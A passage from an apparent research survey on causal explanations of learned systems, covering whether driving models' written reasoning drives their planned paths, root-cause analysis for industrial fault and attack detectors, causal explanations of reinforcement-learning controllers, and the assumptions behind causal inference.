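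When a model writes its reasoning in several steps, researchers who change one step must also choose whether to regenerate the later ones. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which audits general language-model agents, replaces step k with a contradictory one, written do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and has the agent regenerate the later steps and the answer. This measures the step's total effect on the answer. If the later steps were kept, one of them could restate the original conclusion and hide the effect.

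### Stated directions and vanished objects

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in each model's unedited text with the side where its path ended. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

The model whose text and path agree better is the one whose path responds less to what the text says. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and if that instruction sets the direction of both the text and the path, they will agree without either causing the other.

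The result for the Alpamayo models may look worse than it is. Many of their sentences seem to describe nudges, and NVIDIA defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary shift. A car could nudge left round a parked van and, by the end of the planned path, be back in the middle of its lane or following a bend to the right. Comparing directions during the manoeuvre would be fairer.

In another test, the researchers took the object that a model had given as its reason and erased it from the camera images. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new texts cited the erased object, which is good evidence that the texts depend on the images. The planned paths did not always change with the texts. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left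 because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned nearly the same path as before. The paper gives no count of such cases. Even if a path did change with the text, that would not show that the text caused the change, because the edited image can affect the text and the path separately.

### Answering causal questions

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about causes. Its 7,285 questions, based on real street scenes, distinguish between objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, objects that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and objects that are merely visible. "Causal" in the title refers to the subject of the questions. An AI model drafted the causal graph for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the graphs.

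The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 managed 36.9 per cent. Scores below chance may partly reflect formatting, because the scoring program marked answers wrong when it could not read them. Across the models, scores on these questions had almost no correlation with the error of the planned path (r = −0.1). This comparison between models cannot show whether the text affects the path within any one of them.

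In a small experiment in the same paper that tests this more directly, the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with texts that prescribed incompatible manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, and neither did the path of another model, OpenREAD, as long as OpenREAD had the images. The Alpamayo-1.5 result contrasts with the average effects of about half a metre that Manalu and colleagues found over 349 events, but the experiment used a single scene, and an average of that size can easily include scenes in which the text has no effect.

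## Fault detectors in plants and machines traced back to a root cause

Industrial fault detectors monitor streams of numbers, such as temperatures, pressures and valve positions, and raise an alarm when the numbers depart from their normal pattern. Few give written reasons or score named concepts. To decide what to repair, the operator needs to know what went wrong in the plant, but the usual explanation tools show only which readings raised the alarm.

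Faults are rare, so many of these networks train only on normal operation. An autoencoder compresses the readings to a few numbers and rebuilds them. It learns to do this well for normal readings, so a large rebuilding error suggests a fault. Recurrent networks, such as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), process the readings in order, and graph networks pass information along links between sensors. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Based Framework for Early Fault Detection in Wind Turbines* (2025) combines three types of autoencoder, with no causal step, and tests them on 89 turbine-years of public data with 44 labelled faults.

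### Symptoms that outrank their cause

In an invented plant, a valve controls the flow into a tank, the flow affects the level, and the level affects the temperature. The valve sticks. The table gives each deviation in standard units, where one unit is the deviation that engineers tolerate for that reading.

| Reading | Deviation | Share of alarm score | Deviation predicted from its cause | Unexplained part |
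|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 3 | 7% | 0 | 3 |
| Flow | 5 | 19% | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Level | 6 | 27% | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Temperature | 8 | 48% | 7.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose the detector rebuilds every reading at its normal value and adds up the squared errors, giving an alarm score of 9 + 25 + 36 + 64 = 134. Replacing the temperature with a normal reading lowers the score the most, so feature attribution correctly identifies the temperature as the largest contributor to the alarm. But an operator who responded by cooling the tank would leave the valve stuck. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) call this the "symptom-as-cause" trap in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*.

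The last two columns require a causal graph and an equation for each link, estimated from normal operation. Each equation predicts a reading from the actual value of that reading's direct cause, and any part of the reading it fails to predict must have entered the chain at that point. Only the valve has a large unexplained part.

The graph can also show how much of the alarm the fault caused. If each reading is proportional to its cause, Pearl's three-step method keeps the small part of each reading that its cause does not explain, sets the valve's deviation to 0 and recomputes the rest. The temperature's deviation falls to 0.7, and the alarm score falls from 134 to 0.7. The stuck valve therefore caused nearly all of the alarm, although its own reading contributed only 7 per cent.

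Each reading must be predicted from its causes, not its effects. If we predicted the valve's position from the flow, which is an effect of that position, we would expect a deviation of 3.1, find one of 3, and conclude that the valve was fine. Felgueira (2019), in *The Impact of Feature Causality on Normal Behaviour Models*, sorted the inputs of turbine models by their causal relation to the predicted reading and measured how the choice of inputs affected fault detection.

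Many tools for industrial autoencoders do without a graph. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) ranks sensors by rebuilding error and finds the affected subsystem in a look-up table. A more elaborate tool, ARCANA, looks for a small correction that would make the readings normal, which makes it a kind of counterfactual explanation. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies it to heating substations. For readings x, ARCANA chooses the corrected readings x′ that minimise

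(1 − α)·½·‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² + α·‖x′ − x‖₁

where AE is the autoencoder and the last term adds up the sizes of the corrections. The three readings with the largest average corrections become the candidate root causes.

ARCANA assumes that a fault disturbs only a few readings, but the stuck valve disturbed all four. With the simple detector above and the study's setting of α = 0.8, the formula leaves deviations of 4 or less unchanged and reduces larger ones to 4. It corrects the temperature by 4, the level by 2, the flow by 1 and the valve not at all, so the three candidates would not include the valve, which is the real cause. A trained autoencoder also learns how readings move together, so its corrections could differ.

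### Where the graph comes from

Engineers can draw the graph from plant diagrams by following the pipes and control wiring. They can also estimate it from data, usually by testing whether one reading helps to forecast another.

Valve position Granger-causes flow if past valve positions improve forecasts of the flow beyond what past flows and the other recorded readings provide. A common measure of this improvement is ln(σ₁²/σ₂²), where σ₁² is the variance of the forecast error without the valve's past and σ₂² is the variance with it. *Algorithmic Recourse in Abnormal Multivariate Time Series* (2023) models each series as a function of past values plus its own outside term, which corresponds to the part of the flow that past readings don't explain.

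Transfer entropy also measures what the past of X adds to the past of Y, but it allows for relationships of any shape:

T(X → Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ, xₜ) · log [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ) ]

Here yₜ and xₜ stand for the recent histories of the two readings. The result is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y's next value. Estimating these probabilities takes much more data than fitting a linear forecast.

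Other causal discovery algorithms test whether two readings remain related once others are held fixed, as the PC algorithm did for the short-sighted schoolchildren. They use time order to set the direction of the causal arrows. Feedback loops and slow sampling are problems for all of these approaches.

| Source of the graph | Problem with feedback loops | Problem with slow sampling |
|---|---|---|
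| Plant diagram | The arrows form a circle, so every reading in it is upstream of every other | The diagram is still correct, but the data cannot show where in the circle the fault began |
| Granger causality and transfer entropy | A real link can vanish when a controller acts on past readings | Cause and effect move within one interval, so the cause's past adds little |
| Causal discovery for time series | Many algorithms forbid circles within one time step | A loop faster than the sampling becomes such a circle |

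If a controller sets a valve exactly from past temperatures, the valve's past positions add nothing to a forecast of the temperature, because the past temperatures already determine them. Granger causality and transfer entropy from valve to temperature are then both zero, although moving the valve by hand would change the temperature. Real valves have some noise of their own, so the measured link usually weakens instead of vanishing. *Data-driven root-cause analysis for distributed system anomalies* (2016) mentions that Granger causality also has trouble with series whose averages drift.

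A slow sensor near the fault can react later than a fast one further away, so treating the first sensor to deviate as the root cause is not a reliable substitute for using a causal graph. *On the Fly Detection of Root Causes from Observed Data* (2024), a study of computer systems, gives examples in which timing and statistical dependence together still lead to the wrong cause.

Some faults change how one variable affects another instead of shifting a reading. For example, if scale builds up in a heat exchanger, the same level may produce a higher temperature than before. Assaad, Ez-zejjari and Zan (2023), in *Root Cause Identification for Collective Anomalies in Time Series*, start from a known causal graph. They find some root causes from the graph and the order in which anomalies appear, and the rest by comparing direct effects in normal and abnormal periods. Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues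 (2026), in *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data*, look for variables whose causal coefficients have changed. They tested this on simulated data and on records from computer systems and intensive care, but not on plant data.

Wear and repairs can also change the correct graph over time. Zheng and colleagues list evolving causal relationships as an open problem in reliability research.

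### A graph from one working turbine

Chatterjee and Dethlefs (2020), in *Temporal Causal Inference in Wind Turbine SCADA Data Using Deep Learning*, looked for causal links in sensor readings collected by an operating wind turbine's SCADA system. The fullest account is in Chatterjee's doctoral thesis, *The Blessings of Explainable AI in Operations & Maintenance of Wind Turbines* (2021). The data contain 21,392 records of 102 features, generally taken ten minutes apart and divided into 14 groups, including normal operation. The method has four steps.

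1. Train a separate convolutional network to forecast each feature.
2. Take the features with the highest attention scores as its possible causes.
3. Keep a possible cause only if disturbing its series makes the forecast sufficiently worse.
4. Extract the part of the resulting graph that concerns each type of fault.

Step 3 improves on reading attention alone, which was a poor guide to what mattered in driving networks. But, as with the intensive-care network cDEEP, it establishes only a cause of the model's forecast, not a cause in the turbine.

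The forecasts had a mean absolute scaled error of 1.066, compared with 3.901 for the Deconfounder, a statistical method for causal inference. This measure is usually a model's error divided by the error from repeating the last reading. If it was calculated that way here, the networks forecast slightly worse than that simple rule, and their forecasts are a weak basis for a causal graph.

No one knew the true graph, so the researchers could not count correct links. Instead, for their workshop paper, *The Promise of Causal Reasoning in Reliable Decision Support for Wind Turbines* (2020), one of the two authors marked each link as relevant or irrelevant to the fault. On average, 54.81 per cent were marked relevant. The thesis gives 86.95 per cent for normal operation, 66.66 per cent for faults in the blade-angle system and 33 per cent for the gearbox. For three groups, the method found no relevant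 links. These percentages measure agreement with one engineer's expectations, so a surprising but true link could count as a failure.

Sampling is too slow for timing to show which variable is the cause in the main links during normal operation. The thesis gives these links, such as the one between blade angle and rotor speed, a delay of zero. Some other links only connect two statistics of the same quantity, such as the mean and the spread of reactive power.

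Chatterjee and Dethlefs derive their graph from networks that forecast sensor readings, but the thesis predicts faults with different models, including an LSTM. The graph therefore offers a separate diagnosis of the turbine and does not explain the fault predictor, although they say their technique overcomes the black-box nature of deep networks.

Maintenance logs are another possible source of causal chains. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) used a language model to propose 12 chains, each with a confidence level, from 92 logs of one turbine. In one chain, technicians replaced a rotation monitor, then an interface board and finally the generator's encoder. This sequence could equally show a fault spreading or technicians replacing parts until they found the faulty one.

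### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Most chemical-plant studies use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulator that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Researchers typically monitor 52 variables. They know how the simulated plant works and which fault they introduced, so they can check whether a diagnosis is correct, which nobody could do for the turbine.

Early rankings of root causes were sometimes useless. *Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* (2018) compares methods by how many variables someone must check to find the true cause. It reports that for fault 21, every existing method ranked the true cause among the last few variables, so an engineer would have had to check nearly all of them. The paper's own method did better on most faults.

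*A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) compared the graphs learned by several neural methods with the true graph. GVAR and CR-VAE found many false links, while TCDF, which Chatterjee and Dethlefs adapted for the turbine, missed many true ones. The paper's own method, GCD, made the fewest errors overall. These results are good evidence about the links in a simulator, but the paper did not test the methods on alarms from a separate detector.

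*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) builds a learned causal graph into the detector. The learned graph was consistent with the graph known from the process itself, while graphs based on correlation and transfer entropy did not match it. The detector was also the most accurate of those compared, especially on difficult faults such as fault 21. However, this accuracy is for detecting faults, and a detector can flag fault 21 without locating its cause.

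A causal graph can improve a detector without explaining it. *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) uses such a graph to train a detection network faster on the same simulator.

Ordinary attribution can still help identify the subsystem at fault, as Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) found when they applied Integrated Gradients and SHAP to an accurate LSTM fault classifier. This is a more modest goal than finding the first variable to go wrong, and attribution may achieve it whenever a fault's largest effects stay close to where it began. In the valve example, attribution would point to the right subsystem if the valve and the tank belonged to the same one.

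### Alarm floods

When a fault spreads, it can set off so many alarms that the operator cannot easily tell what is happening. *Convolutional kernel based classification of industrial alarm floods* describes how classifiers can compare a new alarm flood with past ones, so that operators can draw on what happened in similar situations.

Manca and Fay (2023), in *Explainable AI for Industrial Alarm Flood Classification Using Counterfactuals*, use counterfactuals to explain how a classifier labels alarm floods. In a hypothetical case, a classifier might label a flood "pump failure" but change the label to "blocked filter" if the low-pressure alarm were absent. The alarm would then be a cause of the classifier's label, but this would not show that low pressure caused the flood, and silencing the alarm would not fix the fault.

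In *XAIProcessLens*, Manca and colleagues present a dashboard that lets users generate counterfactuals to see how a prediction could change. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) offers a similar what-if analysis for a convolutional detector, tested on the public PRONOSTIA data. It is a proof of concept and has no causal model of the machine.

### Comparing a fault with similar normal states

Mishra and colleagues make the most direct comparison between attribution and causal methods. They define a sensor's contribution as the drop in the alarm score when its readings are replaced with normal ones. Standard attribution takes the replacements from normal operation in general, whereas their method takes them from the three normal periods in which the other sensors' readings were most similar to their present readings.

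They tested it on SWaT, a public data set from a scaled-down water-treatment plant, and on MSDS, a data set from a distributed computer system. The faults in SWaT are staged attacks. The table gives the average share of the true root causes that each method ranked in its top three. The figures for random choice are calculated as 3 out of 51 for SWaT and 3 out of 10 for MSDS.

| Method | Basis | SWaT (51 variables) | MSDS (10 variables) |
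|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 0.059 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | Standard attribution | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| RCD | Causal discovery | 0.000 | 0.573 |
| CIRCA | Causal inference | 0.000 | 0.860 |
| AERCA | Granger causality | 0.290 | 0.908 |
| ShaTS | Shapley values for time series | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Similar normal states | 0.537 | 0.948 |

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, did no better than chance on either data set. All five types of network tested on SWaT detected anomalies well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false alarms) between 0.93 and 0.98, so poor detection does not explain the result. KernelSHAP may still have described the alarms faithfully, because it was scored on agreement with the real root causes, not with what the network used.

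RCD and CIRCA were designed for online computer services, and they did much better on MSDS than on SWaT, so their failure on SWaT is not evidence against causal graphs in general. They might do better on SWaT with a graph drawn from the plant's own diagrams.

In the valve example, the new method would find nothing unusual about the valve. It compares the valve's position with its position in normal periods when the flow, level and temperature were similar, and those positions would be similar too. This weakness arises because the method conditions on effects as well as causes. The method should do best when the faulty sensor's reading is inconsistent with all the others, as a false reading often is.

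Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and 2 million observations. They checked the results against process logs and expert-labelled anomalies, and report strong agreement with known failures, but the main text gives no recall figure. In further tests, they added artificial anomalies to single sensors or groups of related sensors, and the method consistently identified the altered ones. This is an easier task because altering recorded numbers does not make a disturbance spread through the furnace, so there are no downstream symptoms to mistake for the cause.

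### Explaining the alarm or diagnosing the plant

The main studies divide between those that explain a detector and those that diagnose the equipment.

| Study | Tested on | Causal graph | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and Dethlefs | Records from a working turbine | Learned from data | The turbine, separately from the fault predictor |
| *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework* | Simulator and two other industrial processes | Learned from data | The process |
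| *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* | Simulator | Learned within the detector | The process, through part of the detector |
| Gravanis and colleagues | Simulator | None | The fault classifier |
| *Enabling Predictive Maintenance* | Data from heating substations | None | The autoencoder |
| Mishra and colleagues | Public data and a working furnace | None | The detector |

The calculation for the stuck valve would combine the two kinds of explanation by changing the valve in a causal model of the plant, working out the other readings and running the detector on them. Testing it properly would require faults that spread through real equipment from a known starting point. For example, engineers could partly close a valve on a pilot plant and check whether the method identifies that valve even when the temperature shows the largest deviation.

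## Attack detectors and learned controllers in industrial control systems

Test attacks on small water plants come close to that experiment, because the people who stage them disturb a known device in real equipment and record when they did it.

An industrial control system runs a physical process such as water treatment. Sensors measure the process, controllers compare the measurements with their targets, and actuators such as pumps and valves carry out the controllers' commands. An attacker with access to the system can replace a sensor reading or actuator command with a false one. The controllers respond to the false value, and the disturbance spreads to devices the attacker did not tamper with.

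Some neural networks in these systems watch the readings for signs of tampering. Others choose the control actions themselves.

### Marking explanations against known tampering

The records from SWaT and from WADI, a water-distribution testbed also in Singapore, list which device the operators manipulated in each attack and when the attack began and ended. Researchers can therefore check whether a list of suspect devices is correct.

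Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, combined 67 manipulations from the two testbeds with 89 from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. They trained convolutional networks (CNNs), LSTMs and gated recurrent unit networks (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs, to predict every reading using the previous 50 time steps. These detectors raise an alarm when the total prediction error is large. They also tested two statistical detectors, AR and PASAD, which model each reading separately.

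The simplest explanation method ranks devices by their prediction error at the moment of the alarm. An earlier study reported that this located eight out of ten SWaT attacks, but it did much worse on the larger set of attacks.

| Detector | Manipulations detected, of 156 | Manipulated device ranked first | In top five | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
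| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |

The statistical detectors caught more manipulations but located fewer of them. Fung and colleagues think this is because a model that treats each reading separately cannot distinguish a manipulated device from another device reacting to it.

They then tried eight attribution methods. Three were LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which is similar to the other two but designed for security work. Four others, including saliency maps and Integrated Gradients, use the network's gradients. The last is a counterfactual method that replaces one device's readings with normal ones and measures the change in the alarm score.

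To test the methods under ideal conditions, the researchers took a stretch of normal readings, treated the network's own prediction as the correct answer, and altered one input. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA found the altered input best. For the CNN on SWaT, its average rank out of 51 was 2.6 with saliency maps, 2.6 with SHAP and 3.8 with LEMNA, compared with 16.4 with raw error.

The order reversed with real alarms. Fung and colleagues' measure, AvgRank, is the manipulated device's average rank divided by the number of devices, so lower is better. For the CNN, raw error scored 0.187, SHAP 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and saliency maps 0.257.

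In the first test, only the altered input can have caused the network's error. In the second, many readings may have changed by the time of a real alarm, so a method that misses the manipulated device may still describe the network faithfully, as with KernelSHAP in the previous section.

### The best moment to explain an alarm

The ranking also depends on when it is computed. If the alarm comes within seconds, most of the network's 50-step input still shows normal operation. If it comes late, the rest of the plant has already reacted to the attack. In one SWaT attack on a water-quality sensor, the GRU raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the manipulation began.

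Fung and colleagues repeated the analysis with the input window starting when the manipulation began. The table shows the CNN's AvgRank.

| Method | Computed at the alarm | Window starts with the manipulation | Same window, manipulations the CNN missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

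An AvgRank of 0.112 would be about sixth place out of 51. LEMNA improved by a similar amount with the other two networks and became the best method for all three. It located manipulations about as well when the CNN had failed to raise an alarm, so attribution could still help someone investigating stored records. But the investigator would need some other reason to look at that period, and in practice nobody knows exactly when the manipulation began.

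Even with the better timing, results varied by device. For the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.034 for continuous actuators, 0.085 for sensors and 0.291 for discrete actuators, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods do badly on discrete actuators because they treat an on-or-off state as a continuous quantity. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) also criticizes LIME, SHAP and LEMNA for scoring devices individually and neglecting the interactions between sensors and actuators.

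Summing the scores from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA worked better than using any one of them alone, and giving saliency maps and LEMNA extra weight for actuators improved the results further. Among realistic times, 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm gave the best results. The researchers compared the weights on the same manipulations they used to judge the result, so the extra weight may help less on new attacks.

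### Detectors with a causal graph

A causal graph should help with exactly this problem, since it can separate a manipulated device from those reacting to it. Han, Absar and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series*, describe AERCA, a detector that learns a Granger-causal graph from normal operation. One part of the network calculates the portion of each reading that past readings do not explain:

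uₜ = xₜ − f(past readings)

A second part rebuilds the readings from these unexplained terms and older readings. A penalty during training keeps the terms for different devices independent. When something goes wrong, AERCA scores each device by z = (u − μ)/σ, where u is the device's unexplained term and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of u in normal operation. The device with the most unusual u is the suspected root cause, just as the stuck valve's reading was the only one with a large unexplained part.

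AERCA ranked a true root cause first at least 99.6 per cent of the time on four simulated data sets, but only 22 per cent of the time on SWaT. On SWaT, its top ten included 45.5 per cent of the root causes. RCD and CIRCA, the causal methods from the earlier comparison, had none in their top five and 30 per cent in their top ten. ε-Diagnosis, which doesn't use a causal graph, had 37.5 per cent in its top ten. Han and colleagues suspect that SWaT has hidden confounders and effects that occur within one time step, both of which Granger causality assumes are absent.

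AERCA's 22 and 45.5 per cent are not comparable with the higher figures, 24 to 39 and 66 to 72 per cent, that Fung and colleagues obtained from their networks' raw errors. Fung and colleagues pooled three systems, counted only detected manipulations and scored one device at a time. Han and colleagues tested AERCA on 20 sequences from SWaT and scored all the root causes in each sequence together.

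It is also unclear how many root variables each sequence had, because the counts Han and colleagues report probably include repeated interventions on the same variable. Their average of 13.35 root variables would mean that picking one of the 51 variables at random is right 26 per cent of the time, more often than AERCA. They also report 30.75 out of 40 for a simulated data set on which the other methods' first choices were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time.

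The closest to a matched comparison is the table by Mishra and colleagues in the previous section, where their own method, which has no causal graph, did much better on SWaT than AERCA. But all six of their figures for AERCA, RCD and CIRCA match Han and colleagues' to three decimal places. Mishra and colleagues probably copied these figures instead of rerunning the methods, so the recording may have been divided differently for their own method than for the other three. There is no good evidence yet that a causal graph locates tampering better than attribution does.

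The results are also uneven across attacks, which the averages don't show. For the 22 attacks numbered 27 or lower, Mishra and colleagues' top three included every manipulated device in seven, only some in another seven, and none in eight.

Other causal detectors have had less demanding tests of their diagnoses:

- *Causal Graph Profiling via Structural Divergence for Robust Anomaly Detection* (2025) detects attacks by comparing the causal graph learned from normal operation with the one learned during an attack. *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.85 for methods of this family on SWaT, but these measure detection, and it leaves studies of root-cause localisation to future work.
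- *GCAD* (2025) looks for changes in Granger-causal relationships. In its worked example from SWaT, an attack on two dosing pumps, the largest changes were in sensors downstream of the pumps.
- *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) asked experts to judge four anomalies. They agreed with the method's first choice in three, but they could see its scores as they decided.
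- *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) only tries to find the right subsystem, using a graph of subsystems. In four SWaT attacks, either the detector did not flag the attacked subsystem or the graph search did not select it.
- *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reads causes from attention weights. It correctly traced one SWaT attack from a water-quality sensor to a pump. In another, it raised an alarm at the right time but did not flag the manipulated pump, which Mishra and colleagues' method found.

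### Why a controller took one action and not another

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step, a network called the policy receives the state of the system and outputs an action, and a reward scores the result. Training makes the policy more likely to output actions that lead to higher reward. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each action as an intervention, do(X = x), because the controller sets X itself.

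*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2019) introduced action influence models to answer "why" and "why not" questions about a policy's choices. These are structural causal models (SCMs) in which each arrow is labelled with an action, so a variable has a different equation for each action that affects it.

1. Draw by hand a graph of how actions affect the state variables and how these lead to rewards.
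2. While the policy trains, record each state, action and result, and fit the equations to them by regression.
3. To answer "why this action?", follow the arrows from the action to the rewards. Report the first variable it changes, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.
4. To answer "why not that action?", calculate the other action's chain from the current state and report where the two chains differ.

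Suppose a heating controller can heat an office now or wait an hour. Its reward is minus the sum of the energy cost and £0.50 for every degree the office is below 20°C when it opens.

| | Heat now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | £0.60 | £0 |
| Temperature at opening | 21°C | 17°C |
| Discomfort penalty | £0 | £1.50 |
| Reward | −0.60 | −1.50 |

The controller doesn't wait because waiting would leave the office three degrees too cold, which carries a larger penalty than heating. The calculation does not infer the noise, so the result is a forecast for offices in this state rather than a structural counterfactual for this particular morning.

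The answer could also be correct about the building but wrong about the policy, because the graph doesn't show how the policy chooses its actions. The policy may have learned to heat whenever the clock reads six, even in a warm office. Someone could test this by giving it a reading of 21°C at six and checking whether it still heats.

Madumal and colleagues checked the link between their models and the policy indirectly, by using the models to predict the policy's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were correct 94.7 per cent of the time for a simplified version of the game StarCraft II, but only 56.9 per cent for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method cannot handle properly. The researchers do not report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common action.

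The number of equations can grow quickly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) counts one for each pair of action and variable, or 36 for the StarCraft agent's four actions and nine variables. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main shortcoming of the original models is that the graph has to be drawn by hand, and later work has learned the graph from data and extended the approach to continuous actions.

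*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closer to explaining the agent's choice of action. Its graph has arrows from parts of the state to the action as well as to the rewards, and training separates the parts that change the agent's behaviour from those that do not.

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a policy succeeds or fails. The researchers add random disturbances to the policy's actions, record the effect on total reward, and fit a small causal model to the results. Because the disturbances are random, the state cannot confound their effect. The researchers found biases and failure modes in policies for controlling a pendulum and for robot table tennis.

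*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with small experiments, reports that causal explanations varied 82 per cent less between similar states than random explanations did, but almost any systematic method should be more stable than random scores. The survey's causal model predicted the system's behaviour very accurately (R² = 0.988), but its attribution scores measure how the current state affects the next one and are calculated without using the policy.

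### Buildings, power grids and process control

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one from 2024 onwards and one from 2025, found no papers that causally explain a reinforcement-learning controller for a building, a power grid or an industrial process. The searches did not cover journals, other websites or news, so such work may exist elsewhere. This report therefore has no results from 2025 or 2026 on whether these explanations work in such settings.

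Researchers train controllers for these systems. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys neural networks that choose how to reconfigure a power grid. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) compares several learning algorithms and explains the controllers with post-hoc XAI methods.

The heating controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives the room temperature, occupancy, electricity price, weather and short-term forecasts. It only makes small adjustments to the thermostat setting, and an ordinary feedback controller runs the heating. The paper describes this design as more interpretable. An engineer can read the new setting but cannot tell from it whether the price or the weather forecast prompted the change.

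A causal graph for this policy would need to include the feedback controller as a mediator between the thermostat setting and the heat. It would also need separate variables for each time step, because today's heating affects tomorrow's readings. The policy has a memory, so someone testing it would have to alter past readings as well as the current one.

Developers usually train heating controllers in building simulators, which could show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) finds few reports of learned controllers in real buildings. Most advanced building controllers in use rely on model predictive control, which chooses actions by forecasting their effects with a model of the building. A table like the one for the office would describe the calculation behind such a controller's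 decision, although the forecasts would be only as accurate as the model.

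## The assumptions behind the causal claims, and how they are tested

We make a claim about the world when we say that an office will be too cold if the heating starts late, that a stuck valve set off an alarm, or that a drug saves lives. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. Data can show that some assumptions are false, but an assumption can pass every available test and still be false.

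### What a claim about the world needs

Estimating the effect of a treatment from hospital records requires three assumptions and a correct causal graph. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) defines the three assumptions for intensive care. The earlier example of a drug that saves only resistant patients can illustrate all four requirements.

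- **No unmeasured confounder (conditional exchangeability).** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who took the drug and those who did not would have fared equally well under the same treatment. If doctors chose whom to treat by blood pressure alone, the records must include either that pressure or the resistance behind it.
- **Cases of every kind (positivity).** Each group of similar patients must include some who took the drug and some who did not.
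- **A well-defined intervention (consistency).** A treatment must have the same outcome however the patient came to receive it. "Lowering blood pressure" fails this test, because a drug and heavy bleeding both lower it.
- **A correct graph.** The graph shows which variables to adjust for and which to leave alone. Adjusting for a mediator, for instance, removes part of the effect.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that the observed distribution determines the effect of every intervention if the causal graph is correct and no two variables share a hidden cause.

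Without positivity, even complete records may not show whether a drug does more good than harm. Suppose doctors gave the drug to every resistant patient and to some of the others. If nobody took it, survival would be 0.25·r + 0.75·0.3, where r is the survival rate of untreated resistant patients. The records include no such patients, so r could be anything from 0 to 1, and overall survival could be anything from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent. More records from the same hospital would not narrow that range. Survival if everyone took the drug is 25 per cent, which falls within the range, so the drug could be raising or lowering survival.

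The kind of intervention also matters, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces to earlier work on "hard" and "soft" interventions. A hard intervention fixes a variable and cuts it off from its usual causes, as do(B = 95) did for the infected patient's blood pressure. A soft intervention shifts the variable but lets its usual causes keep affecting it, which is closer to what most medicines do.

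Someone testing a network has a much easier task.

| Assumption | Claim about patients | Claim about a network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounder | Someone must have recorded whatever influenced both treatment and outcome | The tester sets the input, so nothing else can have influenced it |
| Cases of every kind | The hospital must have treated and untreated patients in each group | The tester can create any input, although it may be unlike the training data |
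| Well-defined intervention | Two ways of lowering blood pressure may affect survival differently | Replacing a reading of 82 with 95 is exact, but "removing the pedestrian" is not |
| Correct graph | Experts or algorithms must supply it | The network's own equations supply it, unless the change starts outside the network, as with an infection |

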